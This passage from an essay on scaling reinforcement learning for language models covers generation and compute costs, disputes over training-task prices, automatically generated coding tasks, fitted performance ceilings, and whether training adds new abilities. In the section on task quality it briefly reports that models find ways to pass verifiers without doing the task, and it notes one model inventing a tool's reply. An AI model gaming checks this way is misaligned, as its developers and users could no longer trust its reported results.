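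Part of the time goes to waiting for the slowest attempts. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer can't update the weights until every attempt in the batch is finished. At each step of generation, a chip reads the model's weights from memory once to produce the next token of every attempt it is running. As the short attempts finish, each read produces fewer tokens, and chips with no attempts left sit idle. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a typical training step with 256 attempts spread over 16 chips. Towards the end, eight or fewer attempts are still running, each past 40,000 tokens, so at least half of the chips can be idle. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding workload in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one.

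Developers can reduce the waiting by running the generator and the trainer at the same time, but Chen and colleagues found that the trainer was still idle 30% to 74% of the time. In one run, they gave the generator three times as many GPUs as the trainer and started more attempts than they needed, so the trainer could use whichever finished first. They discarded 60% of the attempts. In another run, a single attempt took 7,500 seconds, over two hours.

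Adding GPUs speeds up generation less than one might expect. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent with 8 GPUs for weight updates and increased the number for generation from 16 to 32. Generation time fell by only 19%, so the same batch of attempts used about 60% more GPU time. Even with 32 GPUs, generation took 4.5 times as long as the updates. They estimated that with unlimited GPUs, each handling one attempt at a time, generation would still take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for the update, because the model has to write each attempt from beginning to end.

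These figures show that generation is the largest expense in most runs, but not that it is the binding limit. In the run where the trainer idled 74% of the time, usable attempts were scarce largely because the model always solved 55% of the problems, and the system discarded the groups of attempts at those problems. Harder tasks might have helped that run more than extra chips.

### Why longer tasks cost more

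Attempts have grown far beyond the 10,000 tokens that Ord assumed for early reasoning models. *Interlock* (2026) recorded 32,370 completed attempts by software agents. They averaged 84,292 tokens, about 28 turns and 42 tool calls, and one in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. These counts cover the whole recorded interaction, including tokens the model didn't write. With one pass/fail score at the end, the average attempt yields at most 0.000012 bits per recorded token, which falls between Ord's two cases.

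Ord based his higher figure on tests by METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. METR let o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens per task, and o3 succeeded on half the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guessed that a million of these tokens were output. The length of task that models could complete was then doubling about every seven months, and has grown faster since. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback a month.

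Each token also takes more chip time as an attempt gets longer. The model keeps a working memory of everything earlier in the attempt, and *WAR* (2026) explains that as this memory grows, fewer attempts fit on a chip at once. The system may have to interrupt some of them and later recompute the memory it discarded. Adding chips doesn't fix this if the system distributes the attempts badly among them.

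Slow generation also raises the cost of running the environment, which occupies a processor and memory while the model decides what to do next. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that Amazon uses to give coding agents in training their own isolated copies of the software. The service created 3.1 million copies for 122 runs in two weeks. In a sample of those runs, waiting for the model took up 74% to 91% of a copy's lifetime.

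Training can lengthen the attempts. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, and the responses between them roughly tripled in length. Each score then takes more compute as the run goes on.

### Whether a larger budget still pays

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), examines OpenAI's published results. When OpenAI launched o1, it released two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME. In one, a hundredfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. In the other, letting the model think with a hundred times as much computing raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training curve is about half as steep, so covering the same range by training alone would take about 10,000 times the computing. A later graph is roughly consistent with this estimate. From o1 to o3, accuracy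 rose from about 26% to 88% as computing for reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares this with the jumps between early GPT models, each of which took about a hundred times more pre-training. Earlier research equates such a jump with about a thousand times more thinking. By his conversion, the same jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

Companies could ignore the poor return on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of training costs. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase brings that to only 10%. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that companies could perhaps afford one or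 two more tenfold increases. Most further gains would then have to come from longer thinking, which a company pays for each time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI replied that the estimate rests on a few points read from graphs without absolute figures, and that a better training recipe can more than double the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small expense. Epoch AI added that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold per year. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. Such savings should also make training attempts cheaper, although developers may spend them on harder tasks.

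A reader of *How well does RL scale*, the version that Ord posted online, found a gap between the two essays. If a unit of computing always teaches a model 10,000 times less in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, the curve on a graph with a logarithmic scale for computing moves to the right but stays just as steep. The curve flattens only if the model learns less and less per unit of computing as training continues.

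Ord accepted the correction and suggested that longer attempts could explain some of the flattening. R1-Zero's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would make the curve half as steep as pre-training's. Ord estimates that it is only a third as steep, because a gain that takes two tenfold increases in compute in pre-training takes six in reinforcement learning. The reader guessed that the true number of tenfold increases would be three or four.

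Other readers said the comparison was incomplete. One pointed out that extra thinking eventually stops helping, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens, so a model without that training might never match Grok 4, however long it ran. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking productive, and said most of its benefit came from this. Another reader argued that some skills are hardly present in existing text, so pre-training can't supply them however much computing it uses. A company might then sensibly devote most of its computing to reinforcement learning, even if the model improved little for the amount used.

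The reader who corrected Ord also expected the returns to improve. Developers had scaled up computing for reinforcement learning much faster than training tasks, because computing started from a low base and was cheap to increase. A model trained too long on the same tasks gets better at them without improving much on anything else. As attempts take up more of the budget, developers get more for their money by spending it on new tasks.

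## The case that good training tasks are the scarce input

A third view is that good training tasks are the scarce input, and that neither tasks nor computing power helps much without the other. If developers have bought computing power faster than tasks, a shortage of tasks could explain some of the poor returns on extra attempts. A good task has a clear prompt, a working environment, a verifier that can distinguish correct work from incorrect work, and a difficulty that suits the model. This view therefore includes much of the case for reliable checking, but places the difficulty in producing the tasks, because people have to make and test large numbers of them, and more money may not speed that up much.

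### Why compute and tasks need each other

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one raises the value of the other. Suppose a model learns steadily from a task for 300 attempts and then learns nothing more from it. A developer has 1,000 tasks and can run 300,000 attempts. Doubling only the attempts wouldn't help, because the model has already learned all it can from the tasks. If the developer doubled only the tasks, each would get 150 attempts instead of 300, and the model would learn the same amount in total. Doubling both would double what the model learns.

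The quality of tasks also matters more as compute per task rises. Suppose that 30% of tasks costing $100 are sound, that 80% of tasks costing $1,000 are sound, and that the model learns nothing from the others. (These shares are invented for the example.) The developer pays for attempts at every task, sound or not, so the cost per sound task is:

| Compute spent on each task | Buying $100 tasks | Buying $1,000 tasks |
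| --- | --- | --- |
| $24 | $413 | $1,280 |
| $440 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $2,400 | $8,333 | $4,250 |

When attempts are cheap enough that compute costs less than $440 per task, the developer should buy cheap tasks and accept the waste. Above that, the expensive tasks are the better buy.

### Mechanize's estimate

The best-known version of this argument comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They start from the price that xAI charged customers for its model Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. A company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at that price, so they treat it as the real cost of an attempt. In their experience, attempts at the most advanced training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Epoch AI had observed attempts growing about fivefold a year, which would bring the average to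 half a million within a year. With 64 attempts per task, the compute for one task in one run comes to:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

Developers use a task in several experimental and final runs. Erdil and colleagues assume five, which brings the compute cost per task to $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to save money on a task that will use this much compute, and that spending on tasks and spending on compute per task will rise in proportion to each other. They forecast that "within about one year" leading developers would probably pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. At the attempt lengths of the time, the same calculation gives $480 over five runs, which matches their advice that paying much less than $500 per task was already inefficient.

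Mechanize, which published the essay, builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to the leading AI developers, so it gains if they accept the argument. The arithmetic may still be sound, but its inputs need checking. Erdil and colleagues say they took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16 attempts per task for R1-Zero. With 16, the compute cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. Developers do use 64 attempts for some hard tasks, so the higher figure fits those tasks better than the average one.

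The step from compute spending to task prices is weaker. Complementarity implies that a developer should pay more for tasks as compute per task rises, but not that the two amounts should be similar. In the example above, a developer who spends $2,400 on compute per task and can buy $1,000 tasks, 80% of which are sound, should pay at most $1,850 per task for tasks that are always sound. If 95% of the $1,000 tasks were sound, the limit would be about $1,180. The right price depends on how much quality an extra dollar buys, which the essay doesn't estimate.

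### What tasks cost and why good ones are hard to make

Barber and Denain heard that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 in early 2026. That was roughly halfway through Mechanize's forecast period, so the range can't settle whether the forecast came true. Some especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000, but this was rare. At that point the forecast looked too high for ordinary tasks and plausible for the most demanding ones. The predicted growth in attempt length is also doubtful. Attempts in *Interlock* averaged about 84,000 tokens, which is close to Mechanize's figure for 2025 and far below half a million, though attempts at the leading companies may be longer.

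Environments are priced separately from tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks. If it supports 200, it adds $100 to the cost of each task at the lower price and $1,500 at the higher one. Coding environments more often contain a single task, since copying a code repository is comparatively cheap.

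Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main obstacle to producing more tasks was maintaining quality. One founder of an environment company said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. A researcher described the problem of motivating contractors and making sure they don't have a language model do the work. Verifiers rarely work on the first try, because models find ways to pass them without doing the task. Another researcher complained that most website replicas are hastily generated with AI and too buggy to use.

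One founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. If that is common, developers can't quickly buy more good tasks, which is the condition for tasks to be the binding limit. Lead times may be part of the problem. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made tasks "within weeks rather than quarters", which suggests that custom orders can take several months. Sellers have a reason to describe good tasks as scarce, but Barber and Denain heard the same complaints from researchers at companies that train models.

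A task must also be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never passes may be impossible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that some of the hardest become learnable as training proceeds. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones.

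Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve. A set that suits this year's model may be too easy for the next, and the developer then has to replace it even if every verifier is perfect. This also makes Mechanize's assumption of five runs per task uncertain. If a task is useful in only two runs, it uses $960 of compute under the company's other assumptions, which justifies a lower price for the task.

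### The dispute over the cost of an attempt

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation with much lower numbers. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guessed that an attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, or $10 to $1,000 in total. He thought a developer could reasonably spend a similar order of magnitude on the environment. When a commenter pointed him to Mechanize's essay, Greenblatt agreed with its direction but said it probably overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more.

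The commenter traced the difference to the cost per attempt. Mechanize's five runs of 64 attempts each make 320 attempts, well within Greenblatt's range. But each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50, at least 7.5 times Greenblatt's figure. Greenblatt said his figure was lower because companies also train on many smaller tasks, often without long reasoning, and because the prices they charge customers can easily be three times what they pay for the compute.

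| Cost of one attempt | Where the figure comes from | Compute for 320 attempts | A tenth of that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7.50 | Mechanize | $2,400 | $240 |
| $2.50 | Mechanize, with the price of tokens cut to a third | $800 | $80 |
| $1.00 | Greenblatt's upper figure | $320 | $32 |
| $0.10 | Greenblatt's lower figure | $32 | $3.20 |

The markup explains only part of the gap. At $5 per million tokens, $1 pays for a 200,000-token attempt and $0.10 for a 20,000-token one, so most of the remaining difference comes from which tasks people have in mind. Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows considerably for the hardest software tasks. Whether to count the markup depends on whether the company has spare chips. If it has none and could sell everything its chips produce, training costs it the full customer price. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, training costs it much less.

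The last column of the table reflects a second disagreement. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute. Even with Mechanize's costs, that would mean an average of $240 per task, near the bottom of the range that Barber and Denain heard. But those prices were for tasks that developers buy, while the average also includes tasks that a program collects cheaply from public code. Greenblatt found it easier to believe that companies would pay thousands of dollars for some high-quality environments than for a typical one, and the prices from early 2026 fit that view.

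Total budgets give only a rough test of his ratio. Barber and Denain note that The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI puts the company's total spending on research and development compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion. For environments to cost a tenth as much as reinforcement learning compute, Anthropic would have had to spend over $10 billion on that compute in the same year, or much less on environments than it had discussed.

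Greenblatt expected this ratio because he thought companies already have an industrial process for buying more compute, whereas spending on environments is hard to scale up effectively in a short time. A company could therefore spend ten times as much on compute as on tasks even if tasks were the binding limit.

### Whether better environments would bring a jump

Greenblatt wrote his post to argue against an optimistic version of the third view, which held that companies had so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments and that progress would accelerate once they got good ones. He replied that better environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements of the same kind would therefore keep progress on its existing trend. He expected environments to matter a great deal, but thought the trend already included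 their effect, along with that of many other advances that had each looked like a breakthrough to the people working on them.

One objection is that companies may have only recently started to work seriously on environments. Greenblatt answered that this effort would come from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the net gain would be modest. Progress would speed up only if good environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives and companies had hardly begun to benefit from them. He considered this possible but saw little public evidence for it.

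Greenblatt's answer assumes that companies can shift effort between inputs until the returns are about equal. This is hard to reconcile with his view that they can't quickly expand spending on environments. If short supply limits that spending, an extra good environment should be worth more than it costs, and a cheaper way to make good environments could speed up progress noticeably. Greenblatt thought such a breakthrough was possible but unlikely. The most obvious way to achieve it would be to have programs or AI models make the tasks.

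### Whether generated tasks remove the shortage

In programming, developers can collect tasks automatically from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe how this was done for SWE-rebench, a set of tasks drawn from 450,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to projects, on the code-hosting site GitHub. A program keeps the pull requests that solve a described problem and add or change tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the program runs the tests. At least one test must fail before the change, every failing test must pass after it, and the change must not break any others. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the pull requests. That is still a useful number, close to the 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub that DeepSeek used to train its V3.2 model.

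Programs can also create tasks by damaging working code. SWE-smith does this by prompting a language model to introduce subtle errors, or by automatically removing loops and swapping conditions, and keeps each bug that breaks an existing test. It has produced about 88,000 tasks. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) generated command-line tasks from existing problems and from lists of skills.

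Open tasks were plentiful by July 2026. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* lists about 365,000, including 198,000 in software engineering and 137,600 in online research. Prime Intellect, which sells training infrastructure, tested whether several of the software sets gave a usable score. It ran each task's tests with the reference solution applied, when they should pass, and with no solution, when they should fail.

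| Set of tasks | Before checking | Kept | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |

Overall, Prime Intellect kept 34,554 of 65,973 tasks, or 52%. The figure for SWE-rebench V2 is low partly because Prime Intellect removed whole programming languages whose environments didn't work, though it might be possible to repair them. Other tasks depended on a network connection, gave inconsistent results, or counted as solved before the model had done anything. A program can find most of these faults cheaply, before the developer pays for any training. This weakens Mechanize's case against cheap tasks, because the waste in the earlier example arises only if the developer trains on unsound tasks.

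But these checks can't find tests that reject correct solutions. As Prime Intellect points out, the reference solution always passes its own tests, even when they require a particular error message or internal function name. SWE-rebench V2 and similar sets take their tests from real code changes, as SWE-bench Verified did, so they probably also contain overly strict tests like those OpenAI found there. If so, the share of tasks that are sound is lower than the share Prime Intellect kept. Companies also appear to want more tasks than are publicly available. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups so they can make new tasks from the startups' private code.

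Professional work outside programming has no comparable public store of problems with tests attached. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), from the small developer Paper Instruments, describes an attempt to generate such tasks for finance, law, consulting and operations. The company considered using records of real users' requests, but users often leave their assumptions unstated. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a verifier built on that assumption would fail a sensible answer that ranked them by market value. Paper Instruments also rejected expert-written tasks, which were too expensive to produce with enough variety and careful grading. It trained an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, entirely on generated tasks and reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks.

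That result, reported by the developer itself, suggests that generated tasks can improve an already strong model. It doesn't show that they work as well as expert-written ones, because the developer compared the trained model with the untrained base model. Mechanize expects generated tasks to be less varied and to give weaker signals, and predicted that leading developers would move away from them. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that the big companies still concentrated on data from people, although they saw considerable promise in having models write the grading criteria.

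Greenblatt doubted that AI would suddenly take over building environments. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, and that a model would need to complete tasks of about 24 hours with 80% reliability to do this largely alone. In September 2025, he expected models to reach that level in perhaps three years. Until then, he expected them to help people more and more, gradually increasing the supply of tasks. The pipelines of 2026 fit that description, since models already install the software and write many of the bugs while people design the process and investigate failures.

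Developers also have to test how difficult generated tasks are by running repeated attempts at them. To rule out a pass rate of 2% with 95% confidence, a developer needs to see about 150 failures in a row. Those attempts cost $150 at Greenblatt's upper figure of $1 each and over $1,100 at Mechanize's figure of $7.50. The higher total is more than the price of many of the made-to-order tasks that Barber and Denain heard about.

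## How far more compute goes when answers can be checked exactly

Most training runs have an imperfect verifier, attempts that take a lot of compute, and too few good tasks, so it is hard to tell which of the three limits them. Mathematics with answer keys nearly removes the first problem, since the scores are right apart from the occasional faulty key. If a model stops improving under these conditions, the verifier is probably not the main cause.

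### The curve that training follows

The largest published test is the 400,000-GPU-hour study by Khatri and colleagues. They took a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 at random and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each held-back problem, and algebra software compared the answers with the key. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

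R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.61, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. (These are round numbers for illustration, apart from the ceiling.)

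| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.455 | 0.093 |
| 16,000 | 0.548 | 0.093 |
| 64,000 | 0.592 | 0.044 |
| 256,000 | 0.605 | 0.013 |

The last row uses 192,000 more GPU-hours than the row before it and adds about one point. If the ceiling were 0.71 and nothing else changed, the model would reach 0.628 at 16,000 GPU-hours, a value the first curve does not reach at any budget.

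The real curves flatten sooner than this. For their standard recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted a steepness of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. With those values, the model reaches 97% of its possible gain by 16,000 GPU-hours. For the run of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. On that curve, which has a ceiling of 0.645, the second 50,000 GPU-hours took the model from 93% to 98% of its possible gain.

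### What raises the ceiling

Several changes to the training recipe altered the fitted ceiling. Three independent runs of the same recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
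| A batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |

Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers helps because it reduces a mismatch between the generator and the trainer. They run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. The loss type, the formula that turns advantages into weight changes, also mattered. Performance leveled off much higher with two newer formulas than with DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

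Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Running the generator and trainer at the same time also helped mostly with speed. With the batch size fixed, varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 barely changed the curve.

The line between the two lists is not firm. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, every ceiling stayed within the margin of error, even with the older loss or the lower precision. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, counts loss design and precision as matters of efficiency, and lists data, verifier quality and model architecture among the things that can move the ceiling. This classification fits the reversal experiments better than the early comparisons. But higher precision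 helped again on the larger model, so a flaw that is harmless in one run may still lower the ceiling of another.

The ceiling of 0.61 is not mainly due to limited verifiability. The larger model reached 0.71 on the same kind of problems with the same checking software, so the verifier can't be the cause of the difference between the two models. Wrong answer keys could account for some of the remaining gap to 1, but the study doesn't measure how much.

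More hours of the same training don't remove the ceiling either. Extra compute does help if the developer uses it for a larger model, longer attempts or bigger batches, though each has a drawback. Allowing longer attempts moved the midpoint from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272, so a developer with little compute would do worse with them. The larger model looks like the most efficient choice, since it overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, but that comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pre-train it.

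Experiments on pre-training support the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues found that chess models that were better at predicting human games before reinforcement learning generally scored higher on puzzles afterwards. Models with more pre-training also improved faster. They found the same pattern in a language model with a billion weights, which they pre-trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to two much larger pre-trained models. After the first stage, the model with 104 billion weights scored 65.3% on the 2026 AIME problems, and the one with a trillion scored 84.2%.

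*Ring-Zero* also shows that exact checking can fail even in mathematics. As the problems got harder, their answers could take several valid forms, so rule-based matching became unreliable. The developers replaced it with a model that judged whether an answer agreed with the reference answer.

A shortage of tasks could also contribute to the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same problems, and their equation assumes a fixed set of training data. They didn't test whether ten times as many problems, or harder ones, would have raised A. When they added programming problems, the ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, which is within the margin of error of the ceiling without them, but we can infer little from this about the effect of adding more mathematics problems.

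### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

A ceiling is an extrapolation, so its value depends on the curve the researcher chooses. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual shape in pre-training research, to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run. That curve put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score, but the rest of the run contradicted this estimate.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well such curves predict the rest of a training run. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. To the first 200 steps they fitted both the S-shaped curve and one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, without a ceiling. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. When the runs continued to step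 350, the mathematics run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off.

The fitted ceilings were erratic. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the mixed run's ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours but 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. The model had already scored 36.7%, so it had either about 12 points left to gain or about 1. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values don't establish long-run ceilings. Shen and colleagues also say that a ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough for scores to level off.

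This is a serious problem for the comparison of precision and loss types, which used much shorter runs than the final one. It matters less for the 100,000-hour run, whose progress had nearly leveled off by the end. But that progress was measured on problems like those in training, and Cheng and colleagues found predictions less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

### What mathematics training does to other skills

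The same experiments come close to providing the missing test of Ord's claim about narrow learning, because Cheng and colleagues controlled what went into the reinforcement learning. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems and compared both models before and after training.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
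| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen gained almost as much in planning as in mathematics, although the training set contained no planning tasks, so reinforcement learning can improve skills it doesn't reward. But Qwen got worse at calling tools and following instructions, while Gemma got worse at planning and better at calling tools. In one failure, Qwen made the correct tool call, as it had before training, but then invented the tool's reply and repeated the call. Nobody could have predicted these results from the mathematics scores alone. A developer who wants a broadly capable model therefore still needs tasks and verifiers for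 the other skills.

### Tasks the model never solves

An exact verifier doesn't help on a task that the model always fails, because GRPO learns from differences between scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task that was too hard for the model. The developers paid for every attempt, but the average score stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

Switching to a similar algorithm doesn't help when every attempt at a task fails. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a task contributes nothing to training under GRPO, two common alternatives, or the method it proposes. *POPE* (2026) reports that training on these tasks stalls even with larger batches of problems or longer runs. The model keeps improving on easy problems but stops learning from hard ones, so its average score can rise without any progress on the hardest tasks.

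In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems, about 7%, on all 64 attempts. Its pass rate on those problems may not be zero, since a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will still fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a developer can eventually get a signal by generating more of them, so the obstacle is generation cost, but if the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough. In practice the two cases look alike. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that running GRPO directly on problems with no success in 64 attempts brought little or no improvement.

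The usual remedies make the task easier for a while. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrites open-ended problems in simpler formats such as multiple choice, and finds that the gains carry over to the original versions. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from a failed attempt and a reference solution. The first model then tries again with the hint, and the method favours hints whose benefit should last once they are removed. Besides a final answer to check against, each method needs someone to supply a worked solution or an easier version of the problem, which adds to the work of producing tasks.

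### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

If a model can learn only from tasks it sometimes solves, reinforcement learning may do little more than make existing successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring coverage (usually written pass@k), the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with pass rate s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

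Coverage and single-attempt accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has pass rates of 50% and 1% on a hypothetical test's two problems, and training raises the first to 95% but lowers the second to zero. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but expected coverage with 256 attempts at each problem falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in one attempt than the base models they started from, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it could solve in a school arithmetic set, and found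 at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do, the base model's coverage is roughly the most that reinforcement learning can deliver, and a developer near that limit should spend on more pre-training. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, more attempts could keep improving the model.

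Some of the strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that the base model hardly ever solves. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, mathematics training raised the share of puzzles Qwen solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Gemma failed one BoxNet puzzle on all 1,024 attempts before training, so its pass rate was very probably below 0.3%, and solved it on 749 attempts afterwards. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect on hard chess puzzles, where training brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent but also reinforced some wrong ones. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred.

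Cheng and colleagues' results on competition mathematics mostly agree with Yue's. Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 16% to 33%, while its coverage, the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, fell from 27 of 30 to 25. The drop comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times and the other once, so it could easily be due to chance. Coverage on the 2025 problems rose by two.

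For agents that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds small gains from reinforcement learning. On one set of 100 questions, the trained agent solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base agent. It solved five questions that the base agent never solved and failed one that the base agent did solve. On a second set, the net gain was also four. Either result alone could be due to chance. In mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the share of questions solved at least once didn't change.

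The most recent reply, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), supports the sharpening view. It compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, on physics and mathematics, and split each gain into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the base model finished but got wrong on all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases. At tight token limits, finishing made up 82% of the change. On problems chosen because training had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base model scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68, but the base model scored 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens.

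Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of Yang's four problem sets. Eight attempts is a lenient test for new abilities, because a model with a 5% pass rate fails all eight about two times in three, and its later successes would then count as new. The small figure is therefore good evidence against large new abilities in these fields. But the result comes from one researcher's preprint, and all 20 models started from versions that could already reason at length, which leaves less for training to add.

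*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked a single habit, writing "wait" before reconsidering a step. Reinforcement learning rarely produced the habit in base models that lacked it, but more than doubled its frequency in one Olmo 3 model that already had it. Cheng and colleagues counted the distinct solution methods a model used on each of 240 questions. The average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never use it.

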